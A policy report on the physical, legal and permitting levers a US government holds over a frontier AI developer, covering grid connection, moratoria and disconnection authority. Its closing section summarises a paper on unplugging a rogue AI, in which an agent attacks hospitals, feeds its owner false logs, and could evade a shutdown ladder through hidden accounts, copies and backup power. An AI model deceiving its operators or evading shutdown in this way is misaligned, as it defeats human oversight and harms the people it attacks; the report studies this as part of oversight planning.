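# Physical and Coercive Chokepoints a Government Holds over a Domestic AI Developer

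## What a developer depends on and what makes a dependency a chokepoint

An AI developer is a company that trains and runs the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. A developer needs buildings, electricity, chips, network links, staff, money, customers and legal permission to operate, and it gets nearly all of these from others. Some of them are chokepoints, meaning that the developer cannot do without them or quickly replace them, and that a government can cut them off. In this report, "government" means the national authority of the country where the developer is based. US states, such as New York and Texas, have their own powers, as do city and county councils.

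Until recently, few people outside AI safety research and classified planning asked how far a government might go in controlling a leading AI company. That changed in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over the military use of Anthropic's model, Claude, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The larger question is whether a company would stay as dependent as companies are now if it had superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several developers are trying to build it. This report focuses mainly on the short run, from days to about two years, which is less time than it usually takes to build a chip plant or a large power station. The United States is the main case because in May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how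 well large groups of AI processors work together, while China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

### What a developer consists of

Anthropic described its dependencies in unusual detail in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It owns little of the physical plant it uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that between May and October 2026 it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion more through 2029. The rented data centers contain AI chips, which are specialised processors, such as data-center GPUs, that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its engineers have written software that moves work between chips and between cloud companies. It is also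 planning its own data centers, called Anthropic Direct, but outside partners will find the land, arrange the power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

The software is a defense against a supplier that puts its own needs first. That is a real worry because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as investing in it and buying from it. The software is a much weaker defense against the US government. All four suppliers are American companies, and most of the capacity in Anthropic's deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom will be in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. If the government gave all four suppliers the same order at once, Anthropic would have nowhere to move its work.

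A developer does own its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, but the weights are useless without the chips.

In its Series H funding announcement, Anthropic listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Electricity on that scale comes through an interconnection, the approval and equipment that join a large user to the grid. Data centers also have on-site generation, meaning power plants or backup generators that can run without the grid. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, count disconnection from the grid, or the threat of it, among the most powerful restrictions open to a state, but they have state-owned grids in mind. In the United States,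 private utilities regulated by the states deliver most of the electricity, so a federal order to disconnect a developer has to go through a utility or a state regulator.

Anthropic has enough money for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds on hand at about $131 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Its obligations are much larger. Forlini gives $542 to $567 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. The difference is about equal to the SpaceX deals plus the Anthropic Direct rent, so the two may be counting different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes most of this even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time.

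A developer depends on its staff's knowledge as much as their labor. Much of the skill of training a leading model is tacit, which is one reason jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, thinks the frontier is fragile under coercion. Control also rests with very few people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, although an independent trust elects the majority of the board. Anthropic's legal existence depends on a charter from the US state of Delaware, and it may not sell its shares until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the national market regulator, takes effect.

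### Who can interrupt each input

The US Commerce Department works mainly through export controls, which require a company to obtain a government license before it sends listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. These controls also apply inside the country, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). They can therefore cover what a developer shares with its own engineers. The department normally writes a public rule, but it can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter.

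Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared an emergency can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Pentagon can designate a company a supply-chain risk, which bars or limits the company's products in government contracts, and it did this to Anthropic in 2026. A court can order a receivership, which gives control of a company or its assets to a person the court appoints.

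| Input | Who supplies it | Who can interrupt it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Cloud companies, landlords, the developer | Local councils (zoning), environmental agencies, courts |
| Electricity | Utilities, on-site generators | US state utility commissions, the Energy Department in emergencies, utilities under orders |
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, with most factories in Taiwan | Commerce Department, customs |
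| Rented computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | The cloud company itself, alone or under orders |
| Network links | Telecom carriers | Federal Communications Commission, carriers under orders |
| Staff | The labor market, much of it foreign-born | Immigration agencies, security-clearance offices, prosecutors |
| Money | Customers, investors, banks | Treasury, SEC, courts, banks under orders |
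| Customers | Businesses, consumers, public agencies | Pentagon (contracts), Commerce Department (foreign sales) |
| Legal standing | Delaware or another US state | Courts, US state officials, national regulators |

Private firms do much of the work of cutting off a developer. After an official signs the order, a bank closes the account or a utility engineer shuts off the power. Sometimes a private firm acts first. The Cairo Review recounts reports that Amazon's cloud division warned officials in 2026 of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI.

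Developers in China need the same things, but a single party controls the powers over them. The Cairo Review lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory model registration, allocation of computing power and informal administrative guidance. Because Beijing can steer a company in so many ways, it has less reason to seize one.

### Superhuman AI and the holder's own government

Some writers expect superhuman AI to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, including governments. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) shows how much of the argument depends on speed. AI that can do AI research brings the next generation of AI sooner. If progress accelerates, a project that starts slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence,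 and the leader can use the gap to develop weapons or break into other people's computers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive. Developers are at least counting on the acceleration. Mowshowitz, for example, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a business plan with self-improving AI at its core.

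There are good reasons for doubt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI improves in many small steps, a rival one step behind is never helpless. A nuclear power is even harder to dominate because, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains, doing so would require undermining its ability to retaliate. Small groups also start far behind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Developers have grown a great deal since 2014. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion a year, but by the same arithmetic a company of that size would still need a rise of about 150-fold, leaving aside growth elsewhere.

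Most of this debate is about countries and their foreign rivals, but a company has to deal with its own government first. That government polices the land its data centers stand on, and the company has no army to keep the police out. Bostrom expected that large powers, if they saw superhuman AI coming, would want to monitor or take control of the projects. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. Even Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how company leaders or officials might seize a state, starts from the premise that today the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down early. The fear is that AI could make the build-up quick and secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares some of this unease. In an essay that Axios'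 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises, he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

Scholars have argued for some years over whether the largest technology firms already hold something like state power. In Singh and Reuel's review of the debate, Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta describe the firms as near-sovereign rulers of digital space, while Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman stress how exposed a state becomes when transnational companies control its core platforms. Coroado, also cited in the review, does not expect companies to replace states but thinks great wealth may let them capture political power or ignore it. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that a military supplier that reserves the right to suspend service in a crisis gains some operational authority over the armed forces. A firm can have a great deal of such power over users,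 markets and customers and still depend on a regulated utility for its electricity.

### The test: D, R and S

A dependency gives a government real power only if the developer's reserves run out before it can replace the input or get the measure undone. This depends on three lengths of time. The onset delay, D, runs from the government's decision until the input stops. The reserve time, R, is how long the developer can then keep working on what it already holds, such as fuel or cash. The replacement time, S, runs from the government's decision until the developer finds a substitute or gets the measure undone, whichever comes first. Reserves run out at time D + R. If S is longer than that, the developer is harmed for S − (D + R).

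In a hypothetical case, a government orders a utility to disconnect a developer's only large data center. The utility complies in one day, the backup generators have fuel for two, and an equivalent site elsewhere would take eighteen months, or about 548 days. Work stops three days after the order and resumes 548 days after it, a loss of 545 days. Superhuman AI would reduce this loss only if it lengthened D or R or shortened S, and the table shows the effect of some of these changes.

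| Change | D | R | S | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 548 | 545 |
| Lawyers delay the cut by a month | 31 | 2 | 548 | 515 |
| Fuel lasts sixty days | 1 | 60 | 548 | 487 |
| A new site is ready in six months | 1 | 2 | 183 | 180 |
| A court reverses the order on day three | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A day gained anywhere is worth the same, but in this example nearly all the possible gains are in S. Preparation also matters, because a developer that already has an idle second site has a very short S. But the substitute must be beyond the government's reach, or a second order will restart the count.

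Reserve time depends on the measure taken against the developer as well as on the stock it holds. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If every customer left, $131 billion would cover that bill for about 23 quarters. This overstates how long the company could last, because it has other costs and its computing bill is set to rise steeply. If the government froze the accounts, the $131 billion would be out of reach and R would be close to zero.

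Two measures with the same D, R and S can still differ in how useful they are to a government, for example in whether they can target a single firm. An "is informed" letter can, whereas a halt to chip imports would hurt every developer and the government's own suppliers. The wider the damage, the more a government loses by using the power.

Measures also differ in whether they stop present operations or only growth. Refusing a building permit doesn't affect a data center already running, but it can still affect a developer within two years, because developers plan on far more computing than they have. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has its power and permits. Measures against growth can block the contracted capacity that still lacks power or permits. But by Forlini's figures, $125 to $150 billion of Anthropic's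 commitments are for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031, so blocking that part would have little effect on the company in the short run.

A measure can be possible without being lawful. Police can shut down a substation, for example, even if no statute authorizes it. Legality affects D and S in the test, since a utility may hesitate over a legally doubtful order and a judge may reverse it. In practice, a measure can take effect before anyone has settled its legal basis. When the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5 in 2026, it was unclear, according to The Cairo Review, who had the authority to decide whether such a model should be released or held back.

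## Permits, zoning and environmental approvals for new data centers

A large data center in the United States needs approval from several public bodies before it can open. Most are local councils and state agencies, and only some sites need federal approval.

### The approvals for one site

Suppose a company plans a 300-megawatt data center on farmland, with gas turbines for part of the power, diesel generators for backup and water for cooling. The approvals would go roughly as follows, though the times vary a good deal by location and some steps can run at the same time.

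| Approval | Who decides | Usual time | How it stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County or town council | A few months to over a year | No building permit without it; a court can void the vote later |
| Building permits | Local building department | Weeks to months for each stage | Inspectors can halt work or refuse occupancy |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Months; up to a year for large sources | No construction of the turbines; a court can shut them off |
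| Water supply and discharge | City utility, state water agency | Months | No connection, or no right to withdraw or discharge |
| Filling wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | About 45 days for small fills, many months for large ones | No work in the wetland |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency giving land, money or a permit | One to two years | A court can cancel the agency's approval |

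Zoning gives opponents their best chance. Local rules rarely allow a data center on farmland, so the company has to ask elected officials to change the rules for its parcel, and they can refuse. Officials also have to consider voters. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, reports that candidates in several states have blamed election losses on their support for disputed projects. Courts can also overturn an approval. In August 2025, 20 months after a Virginia county approved the Digital Gateway, a data center complex planned beside the Manassas battlefield, a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice of its hearing.

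Officials have much less choice over building permits, since they generally have to approve plans that meet the code. Their power lies in inspection, because an inspector who finds a serious violation can stop work the same day.

The air permit matters most to a company that generates its own power. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant, usually 100 or 250 tons a year, needs a permit before construction starts. The permitting agency has a year to decide once the application is complete. Companies often stay below the threshold by agreeing to limit their generators' hours. If a company goes ahead without a required permit, the state or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can sue, as can private citizens after giving 60 days' notice.

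Water use can be a separate permitting problem. A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day (Banahan and Wilkinson, 2026, *Never Cool Enough*), and New York requires a state permit for any system able to withdraw at least 100,000 gallons a day. A company can avoid much of the problem by recirculating its cooling water, though this usually takes more electricity.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects before it leases land, funds a project or grants certain permits. A private data center on private land may need no such study. Since 2023 agencies have had one year to finish a short study and two years to finish a full one, though these deadlines can be extended. The act doesn't forbid harmful projects, but opponents can sue over a poor study, and a judge who agrees can cancel the approval and require the agency to redo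 the work. These suits became harder to win in May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on what a study must cover.

### The moratoria in New York and Maine

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing discretionary permits for new or expanded data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order took effect immediately, so the onset delay, D, was zero. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order applies to every application the department had not yet declared complete and exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

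The order has gaps. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that towns can still issue their own permits, and that a project can still go ahead if it needs only routine state permits, which officials issue without discretion. The firm also suggests that clients consider shrinking a project to less than 50 megawatts. Splitting one large site into several small ones would not avoid the order, because it counts adjoining facilities together.

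Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but it ends only when the state files a final study of the industry's environmental effects, so a late study would prolong it. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order, while Anderson Kill, another law firm, reads the order as setting a deadline for the study.

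The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests to join New York's grid, more than 8 of which arrived in 2025. Other accounts put the total above 12. The total seems to include other heavy users of electricity, because New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 megawatts. Leading AI developers probably lose little from the pause for now, since ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that New York has not been a destination for the biggest sites.

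The state legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would bar new state permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It is milder than Hochul's order in sparing projects already under construction, but it goes further by adding lasting rules, some of which could affect existing sites. Large data centers would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. On September 2, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it among the bills still on her desk or on their way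 there.

Maine nearly acted first, when its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 megawatts in April 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed, and the legislature failed to override the veto. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers. Both governors are Democrats, and their decisions seem to have differed because of the Jay project.

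### Counting local opposition

Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to Data Center Watch, but apart from New York's order, most of the limits in force come from towns and counties. There is no official national count of these limits, and private counts go out of date quickly.

Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. It sells its figures for the first quarter of 2026. Heatmap, an energy news outlet, counted at least 25 projects that companies cancelled during 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Researchers make these counts by searching local news, public records and company announcements for disputed projects, and they calculate the dollar totals by adding up what companies said they would spend.

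Those totals are a poor measure of lost computing. A six-month delay can add as much to them as an outright refusal, and they can include projects that companies might never have built. A cancellation after protests doesn't prove that the protests caused it, since the company may also have lacked power or a tenant. A company that loses in one county often tries the next. The counts are better evidence that opposition has spread. Further evidence is that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has taken on more than 70 legal matters involving data centers, according to its *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*.

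### xAI's turbines: building first

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has twice run gas turbines before getting air permits for them. The first time was in Memphis, Tennessee, where it opened its Colossus data center in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), says xAI installed and ran at least 35 turbines and other pollution sources there without the necessary permits. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

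xAI then did the same thing across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. This time it had the regulator's blessing. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told the company that the turbines needed no permit, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The agency considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI was running 18 turbines that summer and had raised the number to 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

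The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines, which can generate at least 495 megawatts. It says they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the higher of the two usual permit thresholds. In May it asked the judge to order the turbines shut off while the case went on. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports that the NAACP pointed out that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, which casts doubt on the description "mobile".

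The federal government was divided. Drone footage in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* shows turbines running nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. In June the Justice Department asked the court for permission to join the case and for the case to be dismissed. It argued that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", in a filing quoted in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer supported the request. In October xAI told an appeals court that the US military was using its model, Grok, for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

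The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that on October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the NAACP's suit against xAI but could not dismiss it over the NAACP's objection. Four days later the Justice Department filed a new claim asking her to declare that the suit could not proceed over the department's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30 she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules and that the state agency's contrary advice to xAI did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and neither October ruling ordered it to switch anything off.

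Building before getting permits has worked for xAI so far. The company has had more than a year of electricity from Southaven, and the possible fines look small compared with computing revenue. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Fines for a year would total at most about $45 million if the court treated the plant as one violation, or $1.2 billion if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. SpaceX's deals to supply Anthropic with computing through 2029 are worth up to about a hundred times the larger sum. An order to stop running the turbines would harm xAI far more than a fine, because Colossus 2 could lose hundreds of megawatts at once.

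However, the xAI case is weak evidence of how the government would treat a developer it disfavored. The state regulator, the governor and the Justice Department supported xAI, and its opponent was a private group that had to wait for a judge. A hostile regulator could have refused the exemption in July 2025 and gone to court that summer.

### What Washington can override

Presidents of both parties have tried to speed up data center construction. In January 2025 Joe Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers. Donald Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with a broader one, which told agencies to exempt more projects from environmental review and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger a review. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In September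 2025 the EPA said it would let companies start building the parts of a plant that emit nothing before they had air permits. Banahan and Wilkinson see the Trump administration's changes as part of a wider dismantling of environmental protections while data centers' use of power and water climbs.

These orders change what federal agencies do, but they cannot rezone a county's land or make New York process a permit. Zoning power comes from state law, and the Supreme Court has long held that the federal government may not compel state officials to carry out its programs. A president cannot override local limits on data centers by order, but Congress could override some of them by law, as it did for cell towers in 1996.

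Building on federal land is the best way for a developer to get past local opposition, because county zoning generally doesn't bind a project there. This removes the most political step, but most of the others remain. State agencies usually still handle the air permits, the lease itself can trigger federal environmental review, and the site still needs water and a grid connection.

A president who wanted to hold a developer back would run into the same division of powers. Federal agencies could refuse leases, delay wetland permits, object to some state air permits and sue over violations. They could not stop a willing county from approving a data center on dry private land that draws its power from the grid. A company shut out of New York can build in Texas, and how much time it loses depends on how far along its other sites are. A year-long pause at its only planned site would set it back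 a year, but only about six months if it had an equivalent site six months behind.

China's government has more control over this step. The state owns all urban land, and since 2022 the central government has run a national program that steers new data centers toward chosen regions, many of them in the west.

### New sites and running sites

Nearly all of these powers weaken once a data center is running. American law generally allows an existing lawful use to continue after the zoning changes, and a finished building no longer needs a construction permit. A large source of air pollution must renew its operating permit every five years, but if it applies on time, it can usually keep running while the agency decides. Hochul's order covers construction and expansion, and Maine's bill covered only new facilities.

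A few exceptions apply to data centers already in operation. The EPA can ask a court to halt pollution that poses an imminent and substantial danger to health. If a court would be too slow, the EPA can issue the order itself, for up to 60 days. The order would stop turbines or generators, but a site with enough grid power could keep running. Local officials can close a building that is unsafe to occupy, but they must identify a real defect, which the owner can then fix. A government needs a different power, such as seizure, to take over a sound building.

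Growth is much more exposed to permitting decisions. Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom cover up to ten gigawatts of capacity, enough to fill more than thirty sites like the 300-megawatt one above. A council vote or a judge's ruling can delay any site that lacks its permits by months, regardless of what the president wants.

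## Grid connection and cutting the power to a running site

A government can use electricity against a developer by refusing or delaying a new data center's grid connection, which limits growth, or by cutting power to a site that is already running. American officials have plenty of legal authority to do the first but very little to do the second.

### Getting connected

A company that wants 300 megawatts from the grid applies to the utility that serves the land. The utility's engineers model how the new demand would affect nearby lines and transformers. In most of the country, a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network across one or more states, also checks the effect on the wider system. The utility then gives the company a list of upgrades and a bill. After the company signs and pays a deposit, the utility builds the substation and lines and turns on the power, often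 in stages. The process commonly takes one to several years, and a large transformer alone can take more than two years to arrive.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between US states, and state utility commissions regulate sales to final customers. A data center falls under both. According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC claims sole authority over the terms of transmission service for large users, the related studies, and the cost of network upgrades. The states decide who may sell electricity to a data center, on what terms, and where data centers may be built.

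On June 18, 2026, FERC voted unanimously to order all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large users or propose new ones within 60 days (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators*). FERC wanted faster studies, protection for other customers against the cost of upgrades, and clear terms for data centers that sit beside their own power plants. It also wanted new services for users willing to reduce their demand at times, and a way to study a data center together with a nearby power plant. The Energy Secretary had pressed for action since October 2025, though Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted. The orders did not themselves change any rules, but FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate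 solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

The operators could ask for up to 90 more days, and five submitted their plans in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM, the largest operator, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed studying new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, users that bring their own generation, and making costs visible (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approves PJM's plan, the year covers only the study, and construction would take more time.

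### Rules for cutting data centers first in a shortage

PJM's July 2026 auction for the year starting in mid-2028 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). RTO Insider reports that PJM's independent market monitor wanted large users to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission for them, but FERC denied the monitor's complaint. PJM's board preferred to connect large users and make those without their own new generation accept cuts when supply ran low.

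PJM filed that plan in August. From June 2027, new data centers of 50 megawatts or more that brought no new capacity would have been among the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", which is a matter for the states. The plan also appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC kept only the 50-megawatt definition of a large user and a registry of such users. The decision leaves the question of which customers lose power largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

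Texas had already set its own rules, which it could do because most of the state's grid lies outside FERC's authority. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers users of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows the utility to cut their supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can tell large users with backup generators to run them or to reduce demand, after reasonable notice. The law also makes applicants pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they are seeking the same power elsewhere in the state.

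Some developers will accept interruptions to get connected sooner. A December 2025 order requires PJM to offer four kinds of service to data centers beside power plants, and Mondaq describes two of them as interruptible. One applies until network upgrades are finished, and the other supplies whatever spare power is available on the grid. FERC settled the terms of the new services in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

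All these arrangements are for electricity shortages, and none of them lets an official cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing. But because of them, utilities will install the switches, write the procedures and practice using them, so a valid order to disconnect a developer would take less time to carry out than it would have a few years ago.

Connection rules are also a poor tool for singling out one company, since federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers. A hostile official would do better to delay a connection than to refuse it. If a study normally takes a year, another six months of questions would attract little attention, and the developer would struggle to prove the motive. New supply arrives slowly even when everyone cooperates. Google agreed in October 2026 to buy 890 megawatts from upgrades to existing nuclear plants, and Gayed reports that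 the first upgrade will be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

### Who could order a disconnection

No American statute explicitly allows an official to cut the power to a data center to stop the AI running there. A government would have to stretch a law written for another purpose.

| Who gives the order | Legal basis | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Written to keep electricity flowing in a war or an emergency |
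| Energy Secretary, after the president declares a grid security emergency | Federal Power Act, section 215A | The threat must be to the grid; each order lasts up to 15 days, though the Secretary can renew it |
| President | Defense Production Act | Allows the allocation of energy for national defense, but there is no known case of its use to cut off one company |
| State utility commission | State utility law | Usually requires notice, a hearing and a recognised ground such as unpaid bills |
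| Governor | State emergency law | Varies by state and needs a declared emergency |
| Building official | Local building code | Covers only an immediate hazard to life or property |

Section 202(c), the most obvious candidate, lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity in an emergency. The list of causes is open-ended, so a government lawyer could argue that a dangerous AI system counts. A power to supply electricity is harder to read as a power to withhold it, but the current administration has used the law in unusual ways. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how Trump had the Energy Department use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants, which shifted authority from FERC to the president. During a heatwave in July 2026, the department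 told data centers on the East Coast to run on their backup generators and leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). That is fairly close to an order to leave the grid, although its purpose was to protect the supply to homes.

A utility has to carry out the order to cut power, whoever gives it. Its lawyers read the order first, because a utility generally has a legal duty to serve its customers and could owe damages for cutting one off without good grounds. If they are satisfied, the utility tells the grid operator, so that power plants can reduce their output as demand falls. An engineer in the control room then opens the circuit breakers on the lines that feed the site. Opening the breakers takes minutes, so nearly all of the onset delay, D, comes from the legal steps.

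A government can cut power faster if it owns the utility or doesn't wait for the legal process. In August 2020, Los Angeles mayor Eric Garcetti had the city-owned utility cut power to a rented house whose tenants had held parties in breach of pandemic rules. He had announced the policy two weeks earlier. In June 2021, the Chinese province of Sichuan gave power companies about two days to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines, which are technically similar to data centers. Two state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, and a Chinese developer would have little chance of persuading either to wait for a court ruling.

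### The Brown University paper

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, is the most direct study of cutting power to stop AI. It concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. It considers a court order the realistic option if private firms will not act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that a court order could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

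Colgan and colleagues' main example is a cyber agent that a mid-sized firm has built on a licensed model and runs in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding its owner false logs. They chose a moderate danger on purpose, and accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. They arrange the possible responses as a six-rung ladder, with the power cut last because it is the most damaging and least precise. The first four columns below follow their ladder, and the last applies it to a company whose managers are defying the government.

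| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail against a rogue AI | If managers are defying the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity | The dispute is already in the open |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI has accounts nobody knows about | The developer refuses, but the cloud company may not |
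| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines | Managers can do it, and officials can punish a refusal |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised | The operator is often a separate firm with its own reasons to obey |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges | One missed path may be enough | A missed path won't carry the company's normal business |
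| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computing abroad | Backup power still works, but the company cannot hide the site |

The technical weakness of cutting a site's power is that backup power can keep it running. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers kept running this way after losing their grid connection. Two incidents in Virginia broadly fit that description, although the data centers' own equipment disconnected them. In July 2024 a transmission line fault led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. In 2026 it happened again on twice the scale. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that the demand vanished within seconds and expects compulsory rules that would keep data centers connected through brief disturbances.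 Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, wants rules on how data centers behave. The incidents also suggest that a government should disconnect a very large site in stages, because a sudden drop in demand of several gigawatts can destabilise the grid for everyone else.

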